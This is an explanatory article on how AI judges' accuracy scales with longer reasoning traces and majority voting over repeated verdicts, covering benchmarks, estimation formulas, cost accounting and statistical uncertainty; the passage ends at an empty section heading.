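# How the accuracy of AI judges changes with longer reasoning and repeated verdicts

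## What is an AI judge, and what does its scaling curve show?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of a model, often a different one. It may decide which of two answers to a question is better, whether a mathematical solution is correct, or whether a text meets the requirements in its instructions. Developers use judges to score chatbots, supply the reward signal for training new models, and pick the best of several candidate answers. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). Researchers also call the judge an evaluator, a verifier or a generative reward model.

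One way to reduce an AI judge's mistakes is to let it compute more before giving a final decision. A scaling curve plots the quality of the judge's decisions against the amount of computation used to make them.

### What goes in and what comes out

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes n candidate answers and returns a result R, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. Judging is pointwise when there is one candidate and pairwise when there are two. A verdict is the judge's final decision in a single run.

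*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of AI judges, gives an example of a pairwise comparison. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One assistant repeats nearly the same line about the money supply three times. The other writes short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, receives both conversations, criticises the first answer as repetitive and prefers the second as more helpful and detailed. This verdict is sensible, but GPT-4 also calls the second answer accurate, missing its incorrect claim that bond purchases push interest rates up, when they ordinarily push them down.

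*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives a pointwise example using a school arithmetic problem. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for bundling. How much does he save? The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and answers $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so the correct answer is $34. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a number, scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. A judge that first checked the solution step by step in writing found the error and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over repeated runs.

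Comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 496 comparisons, while pointwise judging takes 32 scores. But separate scores may not reflect a subtle difference between two answers, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

### Why the same judge returns different verdicts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

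p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting the user can choose. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the only possible tokens are "A" and "B", and A's logit is higher by 1. The model then writes A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%. Greedy decoding means taking the most likely token at every step.

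Before giving a verdict of "A" or "B", most judges in this literature write a reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through the question. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges at Meta, and the length of the judges' traces mostly settled at around 500 tokens. At any temperature above 0, each token is a random draw, so one run on Tim's cable bill may recompute the price of the bundle while another skips that step, and the two may reach opposite verdicts.

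Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge less likely to flip its verdict when it sees the same question again, but some flips remain. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question it was still 50% at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found the same problem in stronger models, rerunning four judges from the Gemini and Claude families at temperature 0. The variance of verdicts on an item ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it reached about 40% on close calls.

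Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns in its documentation that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. The most likely cause is changing server load, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab blames for most of the effect in an analysis quoted by Willison (2025). A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. This slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and every token after that can differ.

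Position bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict, is a separate source of inconsistency that can occur without randomness. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in 24%. Asking again with the answers in the same order does not remove this bias.

### The two axes

Sequential scaling uses more compute on one verdict by lengthening its reasoning trace. The experimenter sets a thinking budget, which may be a cap in tokens or an effort setting such as "low". *SLMJury* (2026) caps each judge's output at B tokens, and a parser then extracts a verdict of Correct, Incorrect or Undefined. When B is 10, models that always reason before answering run out of tokens before they reach a verdict, so their curves have no usable starting point there. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design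 Choices Matter?* (2026) varies the effort setting instead. On one classification task, its judges' curve was nearly flat, with scores of 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at the default.

Parallel scaling means sampling several independent verdicts on the same item and combining them. The simplest method is a majority vote, written vote@k for k samples (also voting@k, SC@k or Maj@k). Pointwise scores can be added or averaged. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have their judge give each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, then add up the scores across samples. With eight samples the total can range from 8 to 80, so it can separate answers that would have tied on a single score.

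*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well judges assess instruction-following, reports how two open models perform with longer reasoning and with repeated verdicts. The numbers are rank correlations on its constraint-assessment task, and higher is better.

| Setting | Qwen-3-32B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, thinking off | 0.253 | 0.284 |
| One verdict, thinking on | 0.285 | 0.422 |
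| Majority of 3 | 0.298 | 0.460 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.296 | 0.484 |
| Majority of 7 | 0.298 | 0.484 |

Turning on the reasoning trace improves GLM-4.6's accuracy a great deal. Voting adds a smaller gain, and going from five votes to seven adds nothing. Qwen-3-32B stops improving after three votes. A curve's plateau is the level at which it stops rising even though compute still grows.

A scalar reward model can't use longer reasoning or benefit from repeated verdicts. It returns a number and no text, so it has no reasoning trace to lengthen. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers build one. They take a language model and replace the final layers, which would produce tokens, with a layer that produces a single value. They then train the model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher value. The model makes no random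 draw between input and output, so 32 runs would all return the same score, such as the 0.999 for Tim's cable bill, and averaging them would not change it. A generative reward model writes its evaluation as text, so its samples differ and can be combined. Liu and colleagues also describe a hybrid, the semi-scalar model, which writes a critique and then outputs a number that can vary with the critique.

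### What the vertical axis measures

The most direct measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a label. Its meaning depends on where the labels came from.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Other labels record human preferences, and accuracy then means agreement with people. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators caps accuracy at 60–70% on some older preference collections. Headroom is the gap between a judge's present accuracy and the best score that the task and its labels allow, so a judge at 65% on such data may have none left. The cap varies between datasets. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

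Expert grades cost more and usually cover fewer items. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, three legal experts graded each response in a pilot sample of at least 10% of the questions from each legal domain. The researchers then chose their judge by how closely its scores correlated with the experts'.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, such as a judge's ranking of 20 chatbots and the ranking that people's votes produce. Kendall's version, leaving ties aside, is the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Spearman's version correlates the positions in the two lists. A judge can do well on either measure while getting many single items wrong, because errors that favour no particular chatbot largely cancel out. In *Pinned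 and Still Unstable*, for example, individual verdicts were unstable, but this did not overturn the main judge's overall ranking.

Three benchmarks recur throughout this research. RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024). Its Preference half has 16,038 human votes between chatbot answers, and its Correctness half has 2,555 prompts whose sampled answers a program can check. *JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), has 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

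The score a judge would get by guessing differs between benchmarks. Random guessing scores 50% on RewardBench but 25% on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), because most questions there have one right answer among four. JudgeBench shows each pair of answers in both orders and counts an inconsistent judge as wrong, so random guessing also scores 25%. The scoring rule can affect a score more than the amount of compute does. Whitehouse and colleagues ran the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on JudgeBench and got 67.4% with the answers in one order, 42.3% in the other, and 32.3% when both verdicts had to be right.

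### From voting on answers to voting on verdicts

Researchers used repeated sampling to solve problems before they used it for judging. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 separate chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on the final answer more than faulty ones do.

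The method needs final answers from a fixed set. A judge's verdicts meet that condition, but the argument for the method applies less well to them. Wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem can give many different numbers, so the right number may win with well under half of the votes. When a judge chooses between A and B, all its wrong runs give the same verdict, so the right one needs more than half of the votes.

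Zheng and colleagues had already tested the other method, reasoning before the verdict, in their 2023 study of GPT-4 as a judge. They used ten mathematics questions and showed GPT-4 the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 6 of 20 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues put the two ingredients together. They trained small open models to write out a check of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K sampled traces:

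score = (1/K) · Σₖ p("Yes" | problem, solution, trace k)

They used these scores for best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers to a question and keeping the one the judge rates highest. With K = 32, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. They also plotted problems solved against the number of votes, an early scaling curve for a judge. At all three model sizes, two votes were enough to beat a single greedy verdict. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) continues this line of work by combining repeated evaluation with finer scores and separate criteria.

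### Judging what people cannot check

It matters how a judge improves with compute because people can't easily check every answer. Tan and colleagues argue that human checking is already failing on hard material, since crowdworkers under time pressure cannot reliably verify a complicated proof or program and may pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. As models surpass human abilities, their answers become harder for both people and judges to assess. Extra compute is attractive because it lets the same judge think for longer or give its verdict more often without adding human work.

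Researchers have to test whether longer reasoning or repeated verdicts make an AI judge more accurate. To draw an accuracy curve, they need trustworthy labels, which exist for questions that a program or a competent person can settle. Relying on the curve for answers that nobody can check means assuming that it has the same shape there.

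## How should such a curve be measured?

The best way to build a curve for repeated verdicts is to run the judge n times on every item, store each verdict with its reasoning trace and token count, and then use the stored verdicts to calculate how votes of different sizes would have gone. This takes fewer judge runs than holding a fresh vote for every point on the curve.

### Estimating vote@k

Take an item with 10 stored verdicts, 6 of them correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 verdicts from the 10. The majority is right if the chosen group holds two correct verdicts and one wrong one, which happens in 15 × 4 = 60 ways, or three correct ones, which happens in 20 ways. So vote@3 on this item is 80/120 = 0.667, against 0.6 for a single verdict. For c correct verdicts among n, and an odd k, the general formula is

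vote@k = Σⱼ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), with j running from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, use the same count for models that solve problems.

The formula draws verdicts without replacement. Any three different verdicts in the bank are three real runs of the judge, so each of the 120 groups is a valid sample of a three-verdict vote, and their average is correct in expectation. Another method is to treat 0.6 as the judge's true accuracy on the item and compute the chance that at least two of three independent verdicts are right, which is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. This estimate is biased because it lets one stored verdict enter the same vote more than once.

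The calculation has to be done for each item before averaging. Suppose a judge is right in 10 of 10 runs on one item and in 2 of 10 on another, so its average accuracy is 0.6. Its vote@3 is 1 on the first item and 8/120 = 0.067 on the second, for an average of 0.533. Putting the average accuracy of 0.6 into the formula would wrongly show that voting improved accuracy, when it lowered it.

The bank should also be much larger than the largest k on the plot. When k equals n, only one group is possible, so the last point is based on a single vote per item.

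### Ties, lost verdicts and answer order

An even number of votes can tie. If 6 of 10 verdicts are correct, then of the 45 possible pairs, 15 have two correct verdicts, 24 have one, and 6 have none. Giving ties half credit yields an accuracy of 0.6, the same as for a single verdict. Counting ties as errors yields 0.333, and counting them as successes yields 0.867. An odd number of votes prevents ties only if the judge has two possible verdicts and always returns one of them. Hariri and colleagues therefore ask every experimenter to state a rule for ties and a fallback for items with no usable verdict.

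Unusable verdicts can be common. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because the output reached its 4,096-token cap before the verdict appeared. The paper attributes this to a repetition loop triggered by the smallest thinking budget the model accepts. Requiring the judge to fill in a fixed verdict field removed almost all of these failures. An experimenter who can't prevent them has to decide how to score them. If a judge gives a readable verdict in 76% of its runs and is right in 80% of those, its accuracy is 80% if the failed runs are dropped and 61% if they are counted as errors. The second figure is closer to what a user would get.

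For pairwise judging, half of the bank should show the answers in one order and half in the other, so that a verdict that depends entirely on order appears as a split vote rather than a unanimous one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They also had to shuffle RewardBench, because its data always lists the better answer first, and a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%.

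Random flipping and position bias need separate checks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reran 80 comparisons with the answers swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same candidate model won overall in both. But that candidate was clearly stronger, so the test could have missed an order effect that would appear on closer pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini had also written the answers labelled first, so a preference for its own writing may explain part of this result.

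### Temperature and the single-verdict baseline

Voting can only help if the verdicts differ, so temperature matters. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. Its scores for the same response had a standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures, so the added randomness did not damage the averaged ranking. However, the responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely spaced levels.

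Temperature doesn't control every kind of inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scores judges on instability within pairs of answers, and on its harder set a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 0.378 or 0.379 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), agreement between Claude, GPT and Gemini judges hardly changed across 11 temperature settings. Some disagreement seems to come from the judges themselves rather than from sampling noise.

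It is safest to use one temperature and one prompt for the whole curve and to report both. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* reworded its prompt but kept the meaning the same, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question.

A reported gain also depends on the baseline. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three judges decide whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. They compared one sampled verdict, the majority of three sampled verdicts, and a verdict with sampling turned off (effectively greedy decoding). The scores are balanced accuracy in percent, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries.

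| Judge | One sampled verdict | Greedy verdict | Majority of 3 | Gain over sampled | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Using greedy decoding as the baseline makes voting look better for all three judges. A single sampled run is also a risky baseline. Llama's runs had a standard deviation of 2.06 points, so one lucky run could hide nearly all of the gain from voting.

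The natural baseline for voting is the average accuracy of all the stored verdicts, which is the formula's value at k = 1. It holds the temperature constant, so any rise comes from voting. Greedy decoding is worth plotting separately because many users would otherwise run it, and the judge that Liu and colleagues trained also has both baselines. Greedy and sampled results are not interchangeable. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 problem-solving models from one sampled answer per question. Adding each model's greedy answers as prior evidence cut the variance of the rankings by 16–52%, but it could bias them where greedy and sampled answers disagreed.

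### Imposed and natural length

The main danger in measuring the effect of longer reasoning is comparing the accuracy of a judge's short and long traces. Length was not assigned at random, since harder items tend to produce longer traces, and the judge is also wrong more often on those items.

Pooling easy and hard items can make longer runs look less accurate even when they are more accurate on both, as in this invented example. Suppose there are 100 runs on easy items, of which 80 are short and 90% accurate and 20 are long and 95% accurate. Another 100 runs are on hard items, of which 20 are short and 55% accurate and 80 are long and 65% accurate. When the two sets are pooled, the short runs are 83% accurate and the long runs are 71% accurate.

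Comparing runs on the same item removes differences in difficulty, but a run may still grow long because it has gone wrong. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They resampled each answer until its reasoning fell under a chosen length, and accuracy went down as the permitted length went up. On a problem they inspected, the shorter run took the right approach at once, while the longer one kept backtracking. They suspect that this is typical and that long traces often result from early mistakes.

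An imposed budget avoids both problems, because the experimenter sets the length and runs the same items at every setting. There are three common ways to do it:

- Truncation stops the trace at a limit. Muennighoff and colleagues insert the marker that ends the thinking stage, so the model has to answer with what it has so far.
- Forced continuation suppresses that marker when the model tries to stop, and adds a word such as "Wait".
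- An effort setting or an instruction in the prompt asks for more or less thinking without fixing the number of tokens.

Asking a model to limit its reasoning does not reliably control how many tokens it writes. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt, only 40% of their evaluation runs stayed within it, compared with 100% when they used truncation. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer, longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. The horizontal axis should therefore show the tokens the judge actually wrote, whatever the setting.

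Imposed budgets can distort both ends of the curve. Cutting a trace off halfway may understate what brief thinking can do, because a model working towards a short answer would have written a different trace. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 16% of the high-effort traces from the open model gpt-oss-20b hit an 81,920-token cap, and none of the low-effort ones did. The high-effort point there mixes the effects of more thinking and truncation, so each point should include the percentage of runs that were truncated.

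Forcing a model to keep reasoning changes the content of its trace as well as the length. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model continue twice past the point where it would have stopped. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy stayed at 93.0% when they added "Wait" but fell to 90.2% when they added nothing. Testing without the added word is a useful control because it separates the effect of the extra tokens from that of the prompt to double-check. All of these experiments used models that solve problems, but the same confounding applies to judges, though the effects may differ in size.

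### Counting the compute

Suppose a judge reads 3,000 tokens, covering its instructions, the question and two answers, and writes 500. With a larger budget, it could give eight such verdicts or write one trace eight times as long. The table compares the two. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for gpt-oss-20b of $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million output tokens, which the table uses for its dollar figures.

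| Measure | One short verdict | Eight short verdicts | One long verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Input tokens read | 3,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| Arithmetic (relative) | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Dollars per million items | 140 | 1,120 | 490 |
| Tokens written one after another | 500 | about 500 | 4,000 |

The two options use the same number of output tokens, but the vote costs 2.3 times as much in dollars because the judge processes the whole prompt again for every verdict. The formula for that row is k × (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens). Buvanesh and colleagues also used a model that costs $0.20 per million tokens for both input and output, and at that price the vote would cost four times as much as the long trace.

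The arithmetic row counts floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A common approximation is two per active model parameter for every token read or written, which ignores the extra computation that attention requires on long texts. By that measure, the vote again takes four times as much computation as the long trace. But if the server processes the prompt once and reuses the result for all eight runs, the vote drops from 8 units to 2, the same as the long trace. Anyone reporting FLOPs should therefore say whether the server reused the processed prompt.

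Voting involves less waiting than a single long reasoning trace, because eight runs can proceed in parallel and finish when the slowest one does, while a model has to write a long trace token by token. Hariri, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting latency separately, since it can't sensibly be added to a total of tokens or dollars.

They also want the total to include discarded work. In the resampling experiment in *s1*, getting an answer with under 3,500 thinking tokens took an average of 655 attempts, so plotting these answers at 3,500 tokens leaves out nearly all of the tokens generated. Throwing out poor traces after the judge has finished writing them may improve a vote, but only a rule that stops later runs from starting, or cuts a run short, reduces the total.

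### How large a gain can the data show?

If a judge gets 60% of JudgeBench's 350 items right, the 95% confidence interval is

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 350) = 60% ± 5.1 points

Many of the gains in this literature are smaller than that. Storing more verdicts per item wouldn't solve the problem, because much of the uncertainty comes from which 350 items happened to be in the benchmark. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

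Comparing a single verdict with a vote on the same items gives a more precise estimate of the gain than treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of items. Most items have the same result under both methods, and only those that change affect the gain. If voting corrects r of the single verdict's errors and introduces s new ones across m items, the gain is (r − s)/m and its standard error is √(r + s − (r − s)²/m) / m. With 20 items corrected and 5 new errors out of 350, the gain is 4.3 points, plus or minus 2.8 (two standard errors). Without the pairing, the margin would be about 7 points either way, too wide to distinguish the gain from noise. With a stored bank, each item has a fractional vote@k, and the same reasoning applies to the average of the item-by-item differences.

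Even a paired comparison is imprecise on a very small benchmark. Muennighoff and colleagues compared two versions of their model on the 30 AIME problems, which scored 53.3% and 50.0%. The paired interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. Their headline gain from forced continuation, from 50% to 57%, is two more problems solved.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* accounts for the judge's randomness with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates how results would vary if the study were repeated. Each of its 20,000 repetitions draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps both candidate models' results on each prompt together, draws one of the ten judge runs for that prompt, and recalculates the comparison. With the paper's main judge, 4 to 6 of every 9 neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard were too close to separate, mainly because the benchmarks have a limited number of prompts. For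 a voting curve, each repetition should draw k verdicts and take the vote again. Hariri, Chen and colleagues warn that resampling finished scores omits this variation and can make the interval too narrow.

A smooth curve is weak evidence of precision, because neighbouring points reuse the same items and mostly the same verdicts, so their errors are correlated. Fixing the random seed makes the results reproducible, but doesn't show how much they would change with a different seed.

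### Reliability is not accuracy

A judge is reliable if it keeps giving the same verdict and accurate if that verdict is right. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measures only reliability. It ran two OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers and defined the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied greatly between pairs. The medians were 4% and 6%, and the highest rate for any pair was 56%.

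The study then drew K of the 50 verdicts at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three matched about 90% of the time, and 11 were needed to reach 95%. Three verdicts were enough for 95% on pairs with flip rates under 10%, but 15 reached only 90% on the rest. The study deliberately chose close pairs, in which both answers scored above 9 out of 10 on average, so a more ordinary mix of answers would probably need fewer repeats.

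None of the 29 pairs has a known correct verdict. The paper calls the verdicts that would flip "incorrect outcomes", but the long-run majority may be wrong. If a judge is right in only 20% of runs on an item, adding votes makes its majority verdict more likely to be wrong. Eleven verdicts are therefore enough to find out what these judges usually say about such pairs, but this result doesn't show how many would make them right.

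Flip rates from different papers may not be comparable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree. By that definition, an item with eight verdicts one way and two the other has a flip rate of 36%. The same item has a flip rate of 20% if the rate is defined as the share of verdicts that differ from the majority.

A judge can be highly reliable and still have obvious faults. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, yet favored one position by more than 10 percentage points. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable but right only half the time on shuffled pairs.

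Buvanesh and colleagues offer a way to track the two properties separately as compute grows. They give a judge correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, repeat the whole scoring procedure 20 times at each budget, and estimate p, the probability that a given incorrect solution scores at least as high as a given correct one. That error splits exactly into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. When p is 0.5, each is 0.25, and the judge is wavering. When p is 0.9, squared bias is 0.81 and variance is 0.09, so the judge is consistently wrong. With only 20 repetitions, plugging the observed rate into the formula overstates the squared bias, so the estimate includes a small correction.

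One of their examples is a competition problem about three positive numbers. An incorrect solution assumed that all three were greater than 1, which ruled out the right answer. gpt-oss-20b gave that solution a 10 in 19 of 20 runs when scoring it by itself.

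## How much does longer thinking improve a single verdict?

A vote over those 20 runs would still have given the wrong solution full marks. With longer reasoning, the judge might have found the mistake, for instance by testing a number below 1. Some experiments have measured gains of more than 10 percentage points from longer thinking, while others have measured none, and one paper reported both results. Most of the large gains come from letting a judge write a complete reasoning trace where it previously wrote little or nothing. Pushing a judge to continue after it would have stopped has mainly helped judges trained to use the extra tokens.

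### What a judge can do with more tokens

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a judge that answers immediately can work out very little before giving its verdict. Writing out its reasoning first lets the judge build on intermediate results. On Tim's cable bill, for example, it can calculate the saving itself, compare the result with the candidate's answer, and recheck the steps to find the mispriced bundle.

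Whitehouse and colleagues saw the judges they trained draw up criteria for the question, write their own reference answers, revise their first assessments, and write feedback on poor answers. Which of these habits matters probably depends on the task. A reference answer helps with arithmetic, but a request for a poem has no solution to work out, so the judge has to rely on criteria and on comparing the two poems again.

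### Turning thinking on

Many recent open models can run with or without a reasoning trace, so the two modes are easy to compare. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen 3 models both ways on RewardBench and showed them every pair of answers in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last row is the unweighted average of the four categories.

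| Category | 0.6B, off | 0.6B, on | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Average | 51.9 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 89.7 |

Thinking improves average accuracy by about 10 points at every model size, but the categories that improve most depend on the size. The 4B model had almost no room to improve on ordinary chat and gained most on Reasoning and Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle. The 0.6B model improved on ordinary chat and Reasoning, but stayed below the 50% guessing rate on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to make the harder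 comparisons.

Thinking also required fairly little extra arithmetic. The 4B model used 1.8 times as much on average with thinking as without, since both modes have to read the same prompt. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took 8.2 times the arithmetic and added 4.5 points, while combining three non-thinking verdicts took 3 times the arithmetic and added about 1 point. These figures leave out waiting time, which grows with every token of the reasoning trace.

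The judge's single verdicts were also more consistent with thinking on. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the 4B judge kept its verdict 91% of the time with thinking on and 83% with it off. When they padded the worse answer, its consistency was 83% with thinking and 74% without.

Safety was the exception. The non-thinking 4B judge scored 95.3% with a rubric that described a correct refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests, compared with 87.7% with thinking. The 1.7B judge scored 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with thinking. A judge can't deduce a policy it hasn't been given, however long it reasons. The rubric made the smallest model slightly worse, perhaps because the model couldn't apply it.

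Comparing a judge with thinking on and off can overstate how much it needs its reasoning trace, because training may supply some of the same benefit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely Qwen3 judges agreed with scores from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Before fine-tuning, judges of every size except 1.7B agreed more closely with those scores when thinking was on, and the 1.7B model often skipped the trace even with thinking enabled. After the researchers fine-tuned both the thinking and non-thinking judges on the stronger model's scores, the gap became much smaller. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) also found that larger judges had less to gain from reasoning because they were already more accurate without it.

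### How accuracy rises with the budget

Switching thinking on and off gives only two data points. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) provides a much more detailed curve. Jev is a commercial "decision model" that receives a list of options and returns a probability for each without writing any text. Li and Wagle got the same behaviour from an ordinary open model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reading the probabilities it gave to the option numbers. They then let the model think first, for up to N tokens, and called the result Thinking Jev.

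The test, the public part of JevBench, has 231 items. Each item requires a choice among several options, a yes/no check against stated criteria, or a grade on an ordered scale. These formats are close to pairwise and pointwise judging, but the test covers decisions in general, not just evaluations of a model's output.

| Cap on thinking (tokens) | Average tokens written | Traces finished, of 231 | Accuracy, all items (%) | Accuracy, hard items (%) |
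|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0 | – | 81.4 | 64.9 |
| 128 | 128 | 0 | 82.7 | 65.8 |
| 256 | 255 | 9 | 80.5 | 60.4 |
| 512 | 462 | 104 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| 1,024 | 711 | 133 | 89.2 | 78.4 |
| 2,048 | 1,115 | 162 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| 4,096 | 1,822 | 172 | 94.8 | 90.1 |

Thinking did not improve accuracy at caps of up to 256 tokens. The model tended to begin by restating the task, as it did in 206 of the 231 traces at the 128-token cap, which left little room for reasoning. The dip at 256 tokens could be noise, since the model corrected 9 of the errors it made without thinking and made 11 new ones. The rise at 512 tokens is also uncertain, with 17 errors corrected and 9 new ones, a gap that chance could produce about one time in six. The gain is clear from 1,024 tokens onward, and at that cap the model corrected 24 errors and made 6 new ones.

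Nearly all of the improvement came from hard items, which accounted for 28 of the 31 correct answers the model gained at 4,096 tokens. The model got every easy item right without thinking.

The column of finished traces suggests why the curve has this shape. At the largest cap, 172 traces ended on their own, and only one gave a wrong answer. The other 59 hit the cap, and 11 of those gave wrong answers. The cut-off items were probably harder too, so truncation can't explain the whole difference. But *Concise-9B* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that solve problems. Accuracy rose with the budget, even though longer traces were less often correct on most of its benchmarks, and the paper concludes that a larger budget helps by letting long traces finish. If so, a curve should be flat while there is only room for the preamble, rise as more traces reach a conclusion, and level off once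 nearly all of them do. About a quarter of the Thinking Jev traces were still hitting the cap at 4,096 tokens, so its accuracy may level off only at a larger cap.

Li and Wagle ran each setting only once. The 94.8% would probably not carry over to harder material. The thinking curve covers only JevBench's public items. On the 308 unreleased items, another team's method of reading answers from the same model, without thinking, scored 26.3%, which is below the score of about 29% expected from guessing.

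### Training a judge to use its tokens

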